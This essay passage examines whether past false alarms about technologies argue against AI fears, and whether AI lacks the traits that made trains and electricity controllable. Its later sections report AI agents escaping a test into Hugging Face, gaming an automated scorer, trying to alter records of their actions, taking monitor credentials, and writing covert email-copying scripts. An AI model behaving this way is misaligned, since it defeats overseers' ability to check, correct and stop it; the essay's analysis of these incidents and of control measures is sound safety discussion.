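### The argument at its best

One of the better versions of this argument is Feifer's *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* (2018). Feifer hosted Pessimists Archive, a podcast about old fears of new things, and had spent years reading warnings about dozens of inventions with a collaborator, Louis Anslow. They concluded that people have little idea how an invention will affect the world in the long term, and that the effect is "almost never as bad as predicted". In 1906, for example, the composer John Philip Sousa expected the phonograph to turn the next generation into "human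 phonographs" without soul or expression.

Feifer gives three reasons why people keep making this mistake. They expect a new thing to replace older ones, when it usually exists alongside them. They mistake an unfamiliar habit, such as texting instead of telephoning, for the loss of something human. And established businesses encourage alarm about competitors, as the American dairy industry did when margarine arrived in the 1870s. He adds that false warnings can also do harm. Nineteenth-century doctors who claimed that novels drove women insane, or that bicycles damaged the womb, gave people an excuse to keep women from reading and travelling.

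Feifer allows that present fears may "turn out to be justified", but others make stronger claims. Marc Andreessen, writing for his venture capital firm a16z, claims that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and cites Pessimists Archive as evidence. Dossier calls the historical ledger "lopsided to the point of being nearly one-sided". The title of Schlott's commentary for the Cato Institute ends "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, describes the history of technology as "littered with apocalyptic warnings".

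According to the blogger algon33, who does not quote him directly, Yann LeCun, the former head of AI at Meta, has compared fears of AI doom with old fears of coffee. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), LeCun called predictions of mass job losses from AI "extremely destructive" and told people not to listen to chief executives, who profit when their products seem powerful. His view of fear itself is more careful than the coffee comparison suggests, since The Decoder reports him as saying that people shouldn't dismiss a risk just because it frightens them.

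In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a "Sisyphean cycle" in which people worry about radio, then television, then video games and social media, and researchers start again each time. She complained that the research comes too late to be useful. Her account supports the claim that such fears recur, but it doesn't show that they are baseless.

### Whether people were really afraid

Some of the evidence for past fear is unreliable. The Bavarian medical report on railways, often cited as an example of expert panic, is almost certainly fictitious.

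Electric lighting, the first item on Andreessen's list, is also a doubtful case, because the archive he cites contradicts him. Feifer set out to ask on his podcast why people had feared electricity, but Adam Allerhand, a retired chemistry professor who wrote a history of electric lighting, told him that "people were not afraid of alternating current". Feifer then asked instead why Edison's campaign had failed to frighten people.

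Allerhand probably goes too far the other way, since some New Yorkers threw out their telephones after John Feeks died on the wires. Andreessen defines a moral panic as a contagion that convinces people a technology will destroy the world or society. The New Yorkers who threw out their telephones were afraid of a shock, and few people in the city seem to have believed that arc lamps would destroy the world or society.

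A few bad entries in the record would not matter much if the rest were sound, and doctors certainly did write foolish things about bicycles. It is harder to tell how many people agreed with them. A collector of old warnings finds what newspaper and journal editors chose to print, and one composer's opinion of the phonograph is weak evidence about the public, which kept buying phonographs.

### Fears that came true

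In a post called *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), algon33 reviews the usual examples of mistaken fears and argues that many of the predictions were correct. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people value memorisation less. algon33 also claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but gives no evidence.

Coffee is a poor example of a foolish fear, because people feared it for different reasons and not all of them were wrong. Scott Alexander notes in a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten that kings and queens feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution. People did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and the French Revolution, so monarchs had some reason to worry. A later fear, that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, did not hold up.

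When the Kodak camera went on sale in 1888, people feared that strangers would photograph them without permission. Here too, Dossier answers a different fear, replying that photography "did not end civilization". The prediction was accurate, since strangers with cameras are now everywhere, though most people have stopped minding. Sousa was also partly right, because people sing together at home less than they did.

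*The Doomers Were Right* concedes that many of the dangers never arrived, and it considers the benefits of books, looms and television worth the losses. The predictions were also vague. If someone warns that coffee houses will destroy society, and society then changes a great deal, a later writer can count the warning as either right or wrong.

Dossier makes a fair point about jobs, where the predictions were more definite. People expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but the number of tellers rose for decades because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Dossier admits that such changes are painful for the workers who lose their jobs. If a weaver predicted that machines would ruin weavers, his grandchildren's prosperity does not show that he was wrong.

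### Harm that people prevented

A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted on the warning. This condition matters because a warning that leads people to prevent the harm can look false afterwards.

The clearest example is CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first credible warning to 1974. Governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that this action prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. The success is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people who were spared.

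Complaints helped bring about buried electric wires and automatic brakes on trains, but Fressoz's claim that resistance always made technologies safer is too broad.

This reasoning can become an excuse, because anyone whose warning does not come true can say that the precautions worked. That claim needs separate evidence that the danger was real. Such evidence existed for CFCs, because scientists measured the loss of ozone before the restrictions could have had much effect. But the American vaccination campaign of 1976 cannot have been what stopped swine flu, because only about a fifth of the population had been vaccinated when the government suspended it, and the disease did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

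### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume dealt only with warnings that people had ignored. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, needless precaution, and received no suitable ones. The 2013 sequel therefore included *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's systematic search for such examples. Their search built on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a 2007 article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner.

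The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called an overreaction, and ended up with 88. For each case, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at reviews by national agencies, and then at journal articles.

They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Adding up the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

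| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, loss of ozone, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
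| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin |

The other two false positives were food irradiation, which American regulators were slow to allow, and a crop disease called southern corn leaf blight. The disease had destroyed much of the American corn crop in 1970, and the government had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 in case it came back as badly. It came back but did much less damage. The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism probably doesn't apply to people.

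Of the four cases, swine flu did the most harm to people. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a virus that resembled the deadly influenza of 1918. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of them had died. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The government spent over $100 million on the programme, and later paid $83 million to people who said the vaccine had injured them.

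Only 4 of the 88 cases, or about 5 per cent, passed as false alarms, but this figure can't be applied to all warnings because the cases came mostly from writers who believed that governments overreact. Hansen and Tickner cite one collection, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, for 28 of the 88. The critics could choose their best examples, yet almost a third of the risks turned out to be real, which weakens their case. But the review left out rules that critics hadn't complained about, so it cannot show how often precaution goes wrong in general.

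The definition also excludes some obvious false alarms. Vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents believed the MMR vaccine was linked to autism, but large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner don't count this scare because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense for a study of regulation, but Feifer and Andreessen are writing about fear, and the MMR scare supports their argument. Adding all eleven unregulated alarms to the four false positives would give fifteen, which is too many because the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of the women who used it.

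Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the 2007 article had classified risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and statistical associations as proven causes. Some of the 28 verdicts of real risk do look doubtful, including the one on monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that American regulators consider safe in ordinary amounts. But even if Cox were right about half of the 28, the list of supposed overreactions would still include fourteen real dangers.

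Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Some verdicts would probably change today. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization, for instance, found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings is stronger than their evidence supports, because the agency also hand-picked the ignored warnings.

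### How people choose the panics

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander objects to the logic of the coffee argument, and his objection would apply even if every story about past fears were true. He compares the argument to reasoning that because a foolish person once denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish too. One mistaken fear shows only that fears can be mistaken, which everyone already knew.

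A defender can answer that the coffee example is only a reminder of a long list of mistaken fears. Alexander replies that people have also taken a long list of dangers too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. We can draw a lesson from the first list only if needless panic is more common than neglect, and he doubts that anyone has shown that it is. He also admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear energy a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could release it, but this doesn't show that superintelligent AI is possible.

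An example's value as evidence depends on how someone found it. A groundless fear picked at random from past fears is slight evidence that most were groundless, but one found by looking for groundless fears is no evidence of that. According to Freethink's *Louis Anslow*, Pessimists Archive exists to "jog our collective memories" about hysteria and technophobia. Feifer described its subjects as "innovations now taken for granted". Asbestos insulation and leaded petrol could not qualify, because governments banned them. None of Dossier's nine panics concerns a technology that people gave up because it was harmful.

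The record of mistaken fears also leaves out nuclear weapons, an example Malo Bourgon gave to a Canadian parliamentary committee. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI. According to openparliament.ca, he agreed that many people who warned about past technologies had been wrong, but said that nuclear weapons turned out to be real and that countries treat them very differently from the internet. One could reasonably object that a bomb, unlike a phonograph, is meant to do damage, but asbestos was meant to protect people from fire and still harmed them.

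Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, used a fairer list. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had collected, so that he could judge them with a generation of hindsight. The list includes fluoridated water, asbestos and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Mazur looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones, and found that the best sign was the source. Warnings from scientists working in a conventional way at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates.

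### What a warning is worth

A new technology can be dangerous even after a long record of false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new technologies are seriously harmful, and that people raise the alarm about 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 60 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
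| Harmless | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

In this example, six out of every seven warnings are false, which would leave a long record of mistaken fears. But 90 of the 630 technologies that drew a warning are harmful, so a warning slightly raises the chance that a technology is harmful, from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. The odds of harm start at 1 to 9. The rule multiplies them by the chance of a warning if the technology is harmful (0.9) divided by the chance of a warning if it is harmless (0.6). This ratio is 1.5, so the new odds are 1 to 6, or one chance in seven.

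A warning could count as evidence of safety only if that ratio were below 1, meaning that people warned about harmless technologies more often than harmful ones. This is possible, since people ignore some serious dangers and worry about trivial ones. But a collection of false alarms can't show that the ratio is below 1, because it covers only the 540 harmless technologies that drew warnings, and the ratio also depends on the harmful ones.

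Andreessen claims that every important technology causes a panic. If he is right, harmful and harmless technologies are equally likely to cause one, so the ratio is exactly 1 and a panic leaves the chance of harm at 10 per cent. Anyone who accepts his claim therefore needs other evidence to judge the risk, and has no reason to feel safer because people panicked.

The example also shows that people can miss every correct warning if they collect fears only about technologies they still use. If societies eventually give up all 100 harmful technologies, someone who searches old newspapers for warnings about the remaining 900 will find 540 false alarms and no true warnings, however good the warnings had been overall.

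More accurate warnings would raise the probability of harm further. If a group of scientists warned about 60 per cent of 100 harmful technologies and 10 per cent of 900 harmless ones, 60 of their 150 warnings, or 40 per cent, would be true. Mazur's finding about sources suggests considering who is giving a warning before counting how many earlier ones were mistaken.

History is more useful for choosing the starting figure of 10 per cent. If most technologies have made life better, as Schlott's title claims, then someone who knows nothing else about a new one should expect it to do the same. But that expectation is compatible with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and people often take precautions against much smaller chances. In 1976 American officials expected the swine flu campaign to cost about $135 million. The influenza pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country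 $7 billion. Counting only money, and assuming the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss, the campaign was worth trying if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 2 per cent. The calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which officials did not foresee. Hansen and Tickner count the campaign as a false positive but doubt that the decision was wrong, given what people knew at the time.

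### Whether the fear of AI is the same kind of fear

Two fears can have the same psychological cause even if only one is correct. Feifer's three reasons explain why people might fear a harmless technology, but the same habits of mind would also make them fear a dangerous one. A commercial motive doesn't show that a fear is mistaken either. Edison wanted to damage a competitor, but he was right that alternating current is more dangerous than direct current at the same voltage.

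Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of having something to sell. LeCun's complaint about chief executives is one example. Pitcher suspects that people in the industry talk about extinction to keep investors interested. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists defer to such people merely because they build the technology. These are good reasons to ask for evidence beyond a warner's job title, but they aren't evidence that the warning is false.

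Prospect also says that the warnings of autumn 2026 were "nothing new", since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published similar ones in 2014. Repetition would count against them if the earlier warnings had named a date that passed without incident. But a warning that AI might cause a catastrophe once it becomes much more capable than people isn't a false alarm just because it is repeated before AI reaches that point. In the debate that Prospect describes, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Even a forecast with a date, like this one, would be hard to prove wrong in 2036, because someone who gives a disaster a one-in-ten chance usually expects it not to happen.

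Bourgon told the Canadian committee that AI is different in kind from earlier general-purpose technologies. He argued that a loom automates one physical task, whereas a system that can do the thinking behind such inventions could automate the process of automation itself. If he is right, past fears about looms and phonographs are a poor guide to fears about AI. Anslow, the founder of Pessimists Archive, seems to accept that at least one fear about AI deserves separate treatment. Rational Optimist Society's *The only AI fear to take seriously*, which introduces an interview with him, compares the panic over AI with earlier alarm about chess and the Walkman, but says it will discuss one fear worth "serious consideration".

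A good historical record can also mislead people into expecting a disaster. American officials took the illness at Fort Dix so seriously partly because every new strain of influenza they knew of had caused a major epidemic. They also had two theories about the timing of epidemics, both of which pointed to the late 1970s. Two early studies suggested that the virus was mild. In one, a British experiment, only four of the six volunteers injected with the virus became ill, and only slightly. These studies of the virus itself proved a better guide than the record of earlier epidemics.

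## Does AI lack what made trains and electricity controllable?

Some people who fear AI would also rather study the technology itself than count earlier false alarms. They accept that trains and electricity became safe enough to live with, but think this was possible only because of what trains and electric currents are like. Their argument goes like this:

1. People could bring trains and electricity under control because those technologies had certain features.
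2. AI lacks those features.
3. So the history of trains and electricity is no reason to expect that people will control AI.

The argument seems to depend on four features:

- A train or a current does not act to avoid its controls.
- Engineers understand its mechanism well enough to predict what it will do.
- Its accidents are local, and society survives them.
- People have time to learn from one accident before a much worse one.

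If the argument succeeds, it removes one reason for reassurance but does not show that AI is uncontrollable. It fails if trains and electricity also lacked these features and people controlled them anyway.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a normal technology

The best-known defence of the comparison with electricity is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

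Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that they expect AI to take effect slowly, as electricity did. A new AI method changes little until somebody builds a product from it and organisations alter how they work. Electric motors took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and change how they hired and trained workers. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take decades.

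They also think the danger depends on how much power people give AI, and that organisations hand over important work only after a system has done less important work well. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list controls that do not rely on the AI's good behaviour. Auditors can test a system before its release, and monitors can watch it at work. Operators can limit its access to what a task requires. Engineers can add fail-safes, and "circuit breakers" that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Companies have a reason to want these controls, because unreliable AI is hard to sell. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo leads, while Uber and Cruise, which had worse safety records, dropped out. Narayanan and Kapoor admit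 that social media went differently, since it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused a particular harm.

In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish control from alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend, and say that control without alignment "doesn’t even seem particularly hard". In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. Narayanan (2026) made the same exception in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, but said he was not losing sleep over it.

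After news of AI agents breaking out of tests, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between security specialists and people who see the incidents as a crisis for alignment. They accept that control is not a solved problem and want developers to be liable for harm. They are noticeably less confident than they were a year earlier, although AI can still be a normal technology if controlling it is a hard engineering problem.

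Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor dispute both parts of their case. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario "AI 2027", denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. *AI is not normal technology* points out that even gradual effects would not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies. That is correct, since how slowly a technology arrives is little evidence of what it can do once it is here. But Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument is largely separate from their economic one, so a reader could reject either and keep the other.

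### Aguirre's case that AI is different in kind

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the comparison with earlier technologies fails because of how AI itself works. Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human* that an AI system instead learns how to reach a goal, and what it has learned is stored in an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read. Its developers therefore cannot reliably predict how it will go about a task.

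Aguirre worries specifically about AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks society can govern AI tools that lack this combination, much as it governs other powerful technologies. A system with all three would be "a second species of intelligence", and he considers it inherently uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict it.

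He wants governments to stop such systems from being built. Governments would require companies to account for the computing power they use to train and run AI, and would set hard caps on it. He thinks governments could enforce the caps through chipmakers, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved they had been careless.

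Being unpredictable does not by itself make something uncontrollable. A farmer cannot predict a bull's moods but can still control the bull with a fence. The fence works because the bull is not as clever as the farmer, whereas Aguirre is writing about systems that would be cleverer than the people trying to control them. His conclusion therefore depends more on the systems' superior ability than on their unpredictability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also focused on ability in his own warning in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he asked how people could keep power for ever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

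Narayanan and Kapoor reject that premise. They compare AI with people who use AI, not with unaided people, and doubt that it will be much more capable than those people. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Much of their disagreement with Aguirre depends on whether they are right about this. The history of electricity can't settle the question, because nobody used a dynamo in place of human judgement.

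### Hazards that act against their controls

Electric current escapes wherever insulation fails, but it doesn't do so deliberately. The deliberate resistance to controls on trains and electricity came from people. Some early engine drivers held down the safety valves on their boilers to get more steam, so engineers made valves that were harder to tamper with. New York's electric companies went to court to keep their wires overhead. The London and North Western Railway refused to fit automatic brakes, and Parliament later required them by law. People have therefore controlled technologies despite deliberate opposition, but the opponents were people whom a court could fine.

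AI systems have now themselves acted against the controls placed on them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published an independent investigation in August. According to the summary in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer judged their work. Some also looked for ways to change the records of what they had done.

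On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident. One of its agents wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a "rogue AI" that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the Hugging Face agents only misbehaved. They were trying to get a good score, and developers can change what they reward. Mint's columnist notes that the system rewarded success more cleanly than it rewarded stopping. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as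 being able to examine the inside of the system.

But an AI that tampers with the record interferes with a check, whatever the reason. There is good evidence that AI differs from trains and electricity in this respect, since a locomotive cannot alter an inspector's report.

Deception would also make tests less reliable, because a model could behave well during evaluation and cause harm once it had gained more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but reply that developers now routinely test powerful models for it and that advances in AI help detect deception as well as make it possible.

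Engineers who tested brakes did not have to worry that a brake would behave differently because it was being tested. At the Newark trials in 1875, the inspectors' presence might have made a crew try harder, but it could not have changed how the brake worked.

### Predicting what the machine will do

People controlled trains and electricity without fully understanding them. Fuses protected houses before the electron was discovered in 1897, and the French Academy of Sciences could not explain the broken axle that caused the Versailles disaster. But engineers could measure and extrapolate. If a train can stop within 275 yards from 50 miles an hour, then stopping from 60 at the same rate of slowing takes about 396 yards, or (60/50)² × 275. The real distance was somewhat longer because brake blocks grip less well at higher speeds, but engineers could measure the difference by experiment.

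Developers have no equally reliable way to predict how a model that behaved well in one test will behave in a different situation. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually happens once somebody suspects an infection.

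Narayanan and Kapoor use the sepsis tool to explain why cautious organisations adopt complex AI slowly. The case also supports Aguirre, because hospitals were already using the tool when its failure was discovered. But people did find the mistake, and they could fully understand it.

A defender of the normal view can also say that prediction matters less if confinement works. A bank does not need to predict which clerk will steal if no clerk can move more than a small sum alone. This reply is strong for a system that reads X-rays and has no access to anything else, but weaker for agents that are useful because they can access email, the web and other software. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of an environment that OpenAI had built to confine them.

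### How far an accident spreads

Railway accidents were local almost by definition. The crash at Armagh killed dozens of people, but it could not stop trains in Scotland. Electrical accidents were also local at first, affecting one lineman or one house at a time, but they became less so as engineers joined their networks together. In 2025, protective equipment with unsuitable settings disconnected power plants across Spain within seconds, and two countries lost power. So a technology's hazards can start out local and become widespread as people come to depend on it.

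AI incidents so far look more like Armagh than the blackout. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, says Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. That is serious for the company, but most other companies would not have noticed. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* accepts that the incidents did no significant damage, but argues that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

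AI accidents may spread further than train accidents, because thousands of copies of a program can fail in the same minute, while carriages that share a faulty brake design rarely do. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They also imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on all of them. They recommend not depending on a single system, and being ready to limit the damage and recover. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, stock exchanges similarly added rules that halt trading.

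None of this would help after an accident that nobody survived, the possibility that worried Huzar in the 1850s. Narayanan and Kapoor call such a catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a lower priority. The comparison is not very reassuring, because astronomers had good reason to keep watching while the figure was 2 per cent, and because an asteroid cannot react to being observed, as a misaligned AI might.

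### How much time there is to learn

Societies had plenty of time to make trains safe and wasted much of it. Freewheeling blames the British companies for delaying remedies they knew about, and says that 1901 was the first year in which the railways killed no one. That can only mean passengers in train accidents, because more than two in every thousand British trainmen died at work that year. In 1910 an exhausted signalman at Hawes Junction, in the north of England, forgot that a line was occupied and let an express onto it. The collision killed twelve passengers, twenty-one years after the law that was supposed to prevent such accidents.

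How quickly people learned therefore depended less on how much time passed than on whether anyone had to act. Parliament acted within weeks of the Armagh rail disaster because officials had worked out the requirements long before. A technology that develops faster leaves governments less time to respond, but they can respond quickly if they have prepared.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that there is time to adapt to AI is that more people have tried it than depend on it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and by July 2026 Narayanan himself was saying that AI's abilities in software and AI research were advancing very rapidly.

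Slow adoption also protects against only some dangers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to reorganise. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with their 2025 guide, which says that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents any route to the internet is a kind of deployment, but slow adoption by customers would not protect against that kind.

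The New Indian Express reports that OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's disclosure, to get a full picture of what had happened. It also says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reportedly now gets five days to test them before release, down from five weeks. If so, the time to learn is shrinking because of developers' choices, not because of the technology itself, although competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. OpenAI says it must keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed".

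### Proposed brakes for AI

In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Several proposals focus on stopping such systems.

Astral Codex Ten asks whether the AI that attacked Hugging Face would have resisted being turned off if shutdown would have prevented it from getting a good score. One remedy would be to train models to accept shutdown.

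Such training is more like a rule book for railway staff than a brake. Westinghouse's automatic brake worked whether or not the driver approved, but a rule that a model must accept shutdown helps only if the model follows it. The rule could still be valuable. Signalmen mostly followed their rules, and railways depended on that. But the railways also fitted interlocking, which physically prevented some of the worst mistakes. The equivalent for AI would be a way to cut off a system's computers or its access without the system being able to interfere.

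U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Lieu as saying that the bill deals with advanced models that have escaped their guardrails or had too few. The U.S. government already has a blunter tool in export controls. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the government used them to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calls this a de facto kill switch with serious due process problems. Export controls can keep customers from using a model, but they would not have stopped agents inside OpenAI's own test.

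An off switch only helps if someone knows when to press it. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems about a week later, on 19 July. On a fast train, even a few seconds' delay can be too long. According to The New Indian Express, agents also obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them. This is a reason to prefer automatic brakes, such as the circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, provided the AI system cannot access them.

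Stopping a technology must also be safe. OpenAI could have ended its test at any moment without hurting anybody. If hospitals and electricity networks come to rely on AI, turning it off could itself do harm, as a total blackout does. AI systems are therefore easiest to stop now, before much depends on them.

### Rules for machines and rules for uses

Many writers want governments to regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology alone. The Spectator Australia cites electricity as a precedent, arguing that it was and is dangerous, yet industrial countries did not impose comprehensive regulations on it as a technology. Brookings claims that Americans never regulated railway tracks and switches, and compares regulating AI itself to regulating the wind.

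Railway law is a bad precedent for that advice. Britain regulated both tracks and switches, contrary to the claim. Parliament fixed the distance between the rails for most new lines in 1846, and from 1889 the Board of Trade could order companies to interlock their points, which Americans call switches. The American law of 1893 did not regulate track, and the federal government set no general safety standards for it until the 1970s. But the 1893 law did require power brakes and automatic couplers. Congress wanted to protect workers, one of the effects Brookings lists, and did so by regulating the trains themselves.

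The Spectator Australia is right that no single law covered everything electrical. But from 1882 Britain could attach safety rules to a company's permission to supply current, and American cities later adopted a code for wires and fittings. These rules were the same whether the customer was lighting a church or running a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reason to focus on uses. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for advertising or fraud, so a rule about the model would either block honest customers or miss criminals. Filters on incoming email and checks on payments work better. This argument applies to misuse, where the danger comes from the person, but not to agents that break out of a test, where the fault lies in the system or in how its developer confined it. Railways likewise needed rules for both reckless companies and weak brakes.

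*The 'Old AI'*, by Sam Clarke and Di Cooke, draws lessons for AI from early electricity law, including that accidents create brief opportunities to pass rules. Clarke and Cooke worry that after an AI accident, governments will target only the company, use or kind of model involved and miss the general cause. The European Union's AI Act adds to their worry because it regulates systems by use. The law passed after Armagh avoided this mistake. It covered passenger railways in general, not just steep lines in Ireland, because officials already had general requirements to put in it.

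Clarke and Cooke also point out that people accept close monitoring of electricity. Every house has a meter, and a fuse box that limits how much current it can draw. They suggest that monitoring computing power might come to seem just as ordinary, which would help Aguirre's proposal. But an electrician chooses a fuse by knowing how much current the wire can carry. Nobody knows in the same way how much computation makes an AI system dangerous, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed. Clarke and Cooke, who warn that they are not historians, also wrongly claim that neither alternating nor direct current is inherently more dangerous. Alternating current is more dangerous at the same voltage.

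The James Madison Institute's *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation* (2026) praises the American habit, from steamboats to railroads, of trying a technology first and regulating it later. That is a fair description of the period, but Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats among the industries in which competing companies neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost, and thousands of railroad workers were killed or injured before Congress acted.

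Fortune (2024) reports that most business leaders at a Harvard conference thought it was too early to regulate AI. The law professor Noah Feldman replied that regulation does not prevent growth, and used electricity as his example. British history partly supports him. According to Clarke and Cooke, Britain caught up with the best American practice nine years after it set up a public board to build the national grid. But promoters in the 1880s blamed the British law of 1882 for discouraging investment, so a badly designed rule can slow a technology down. This history is more useful for choosing which rules to adopt than for deciding whether to have any.

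### The nuclear comparison

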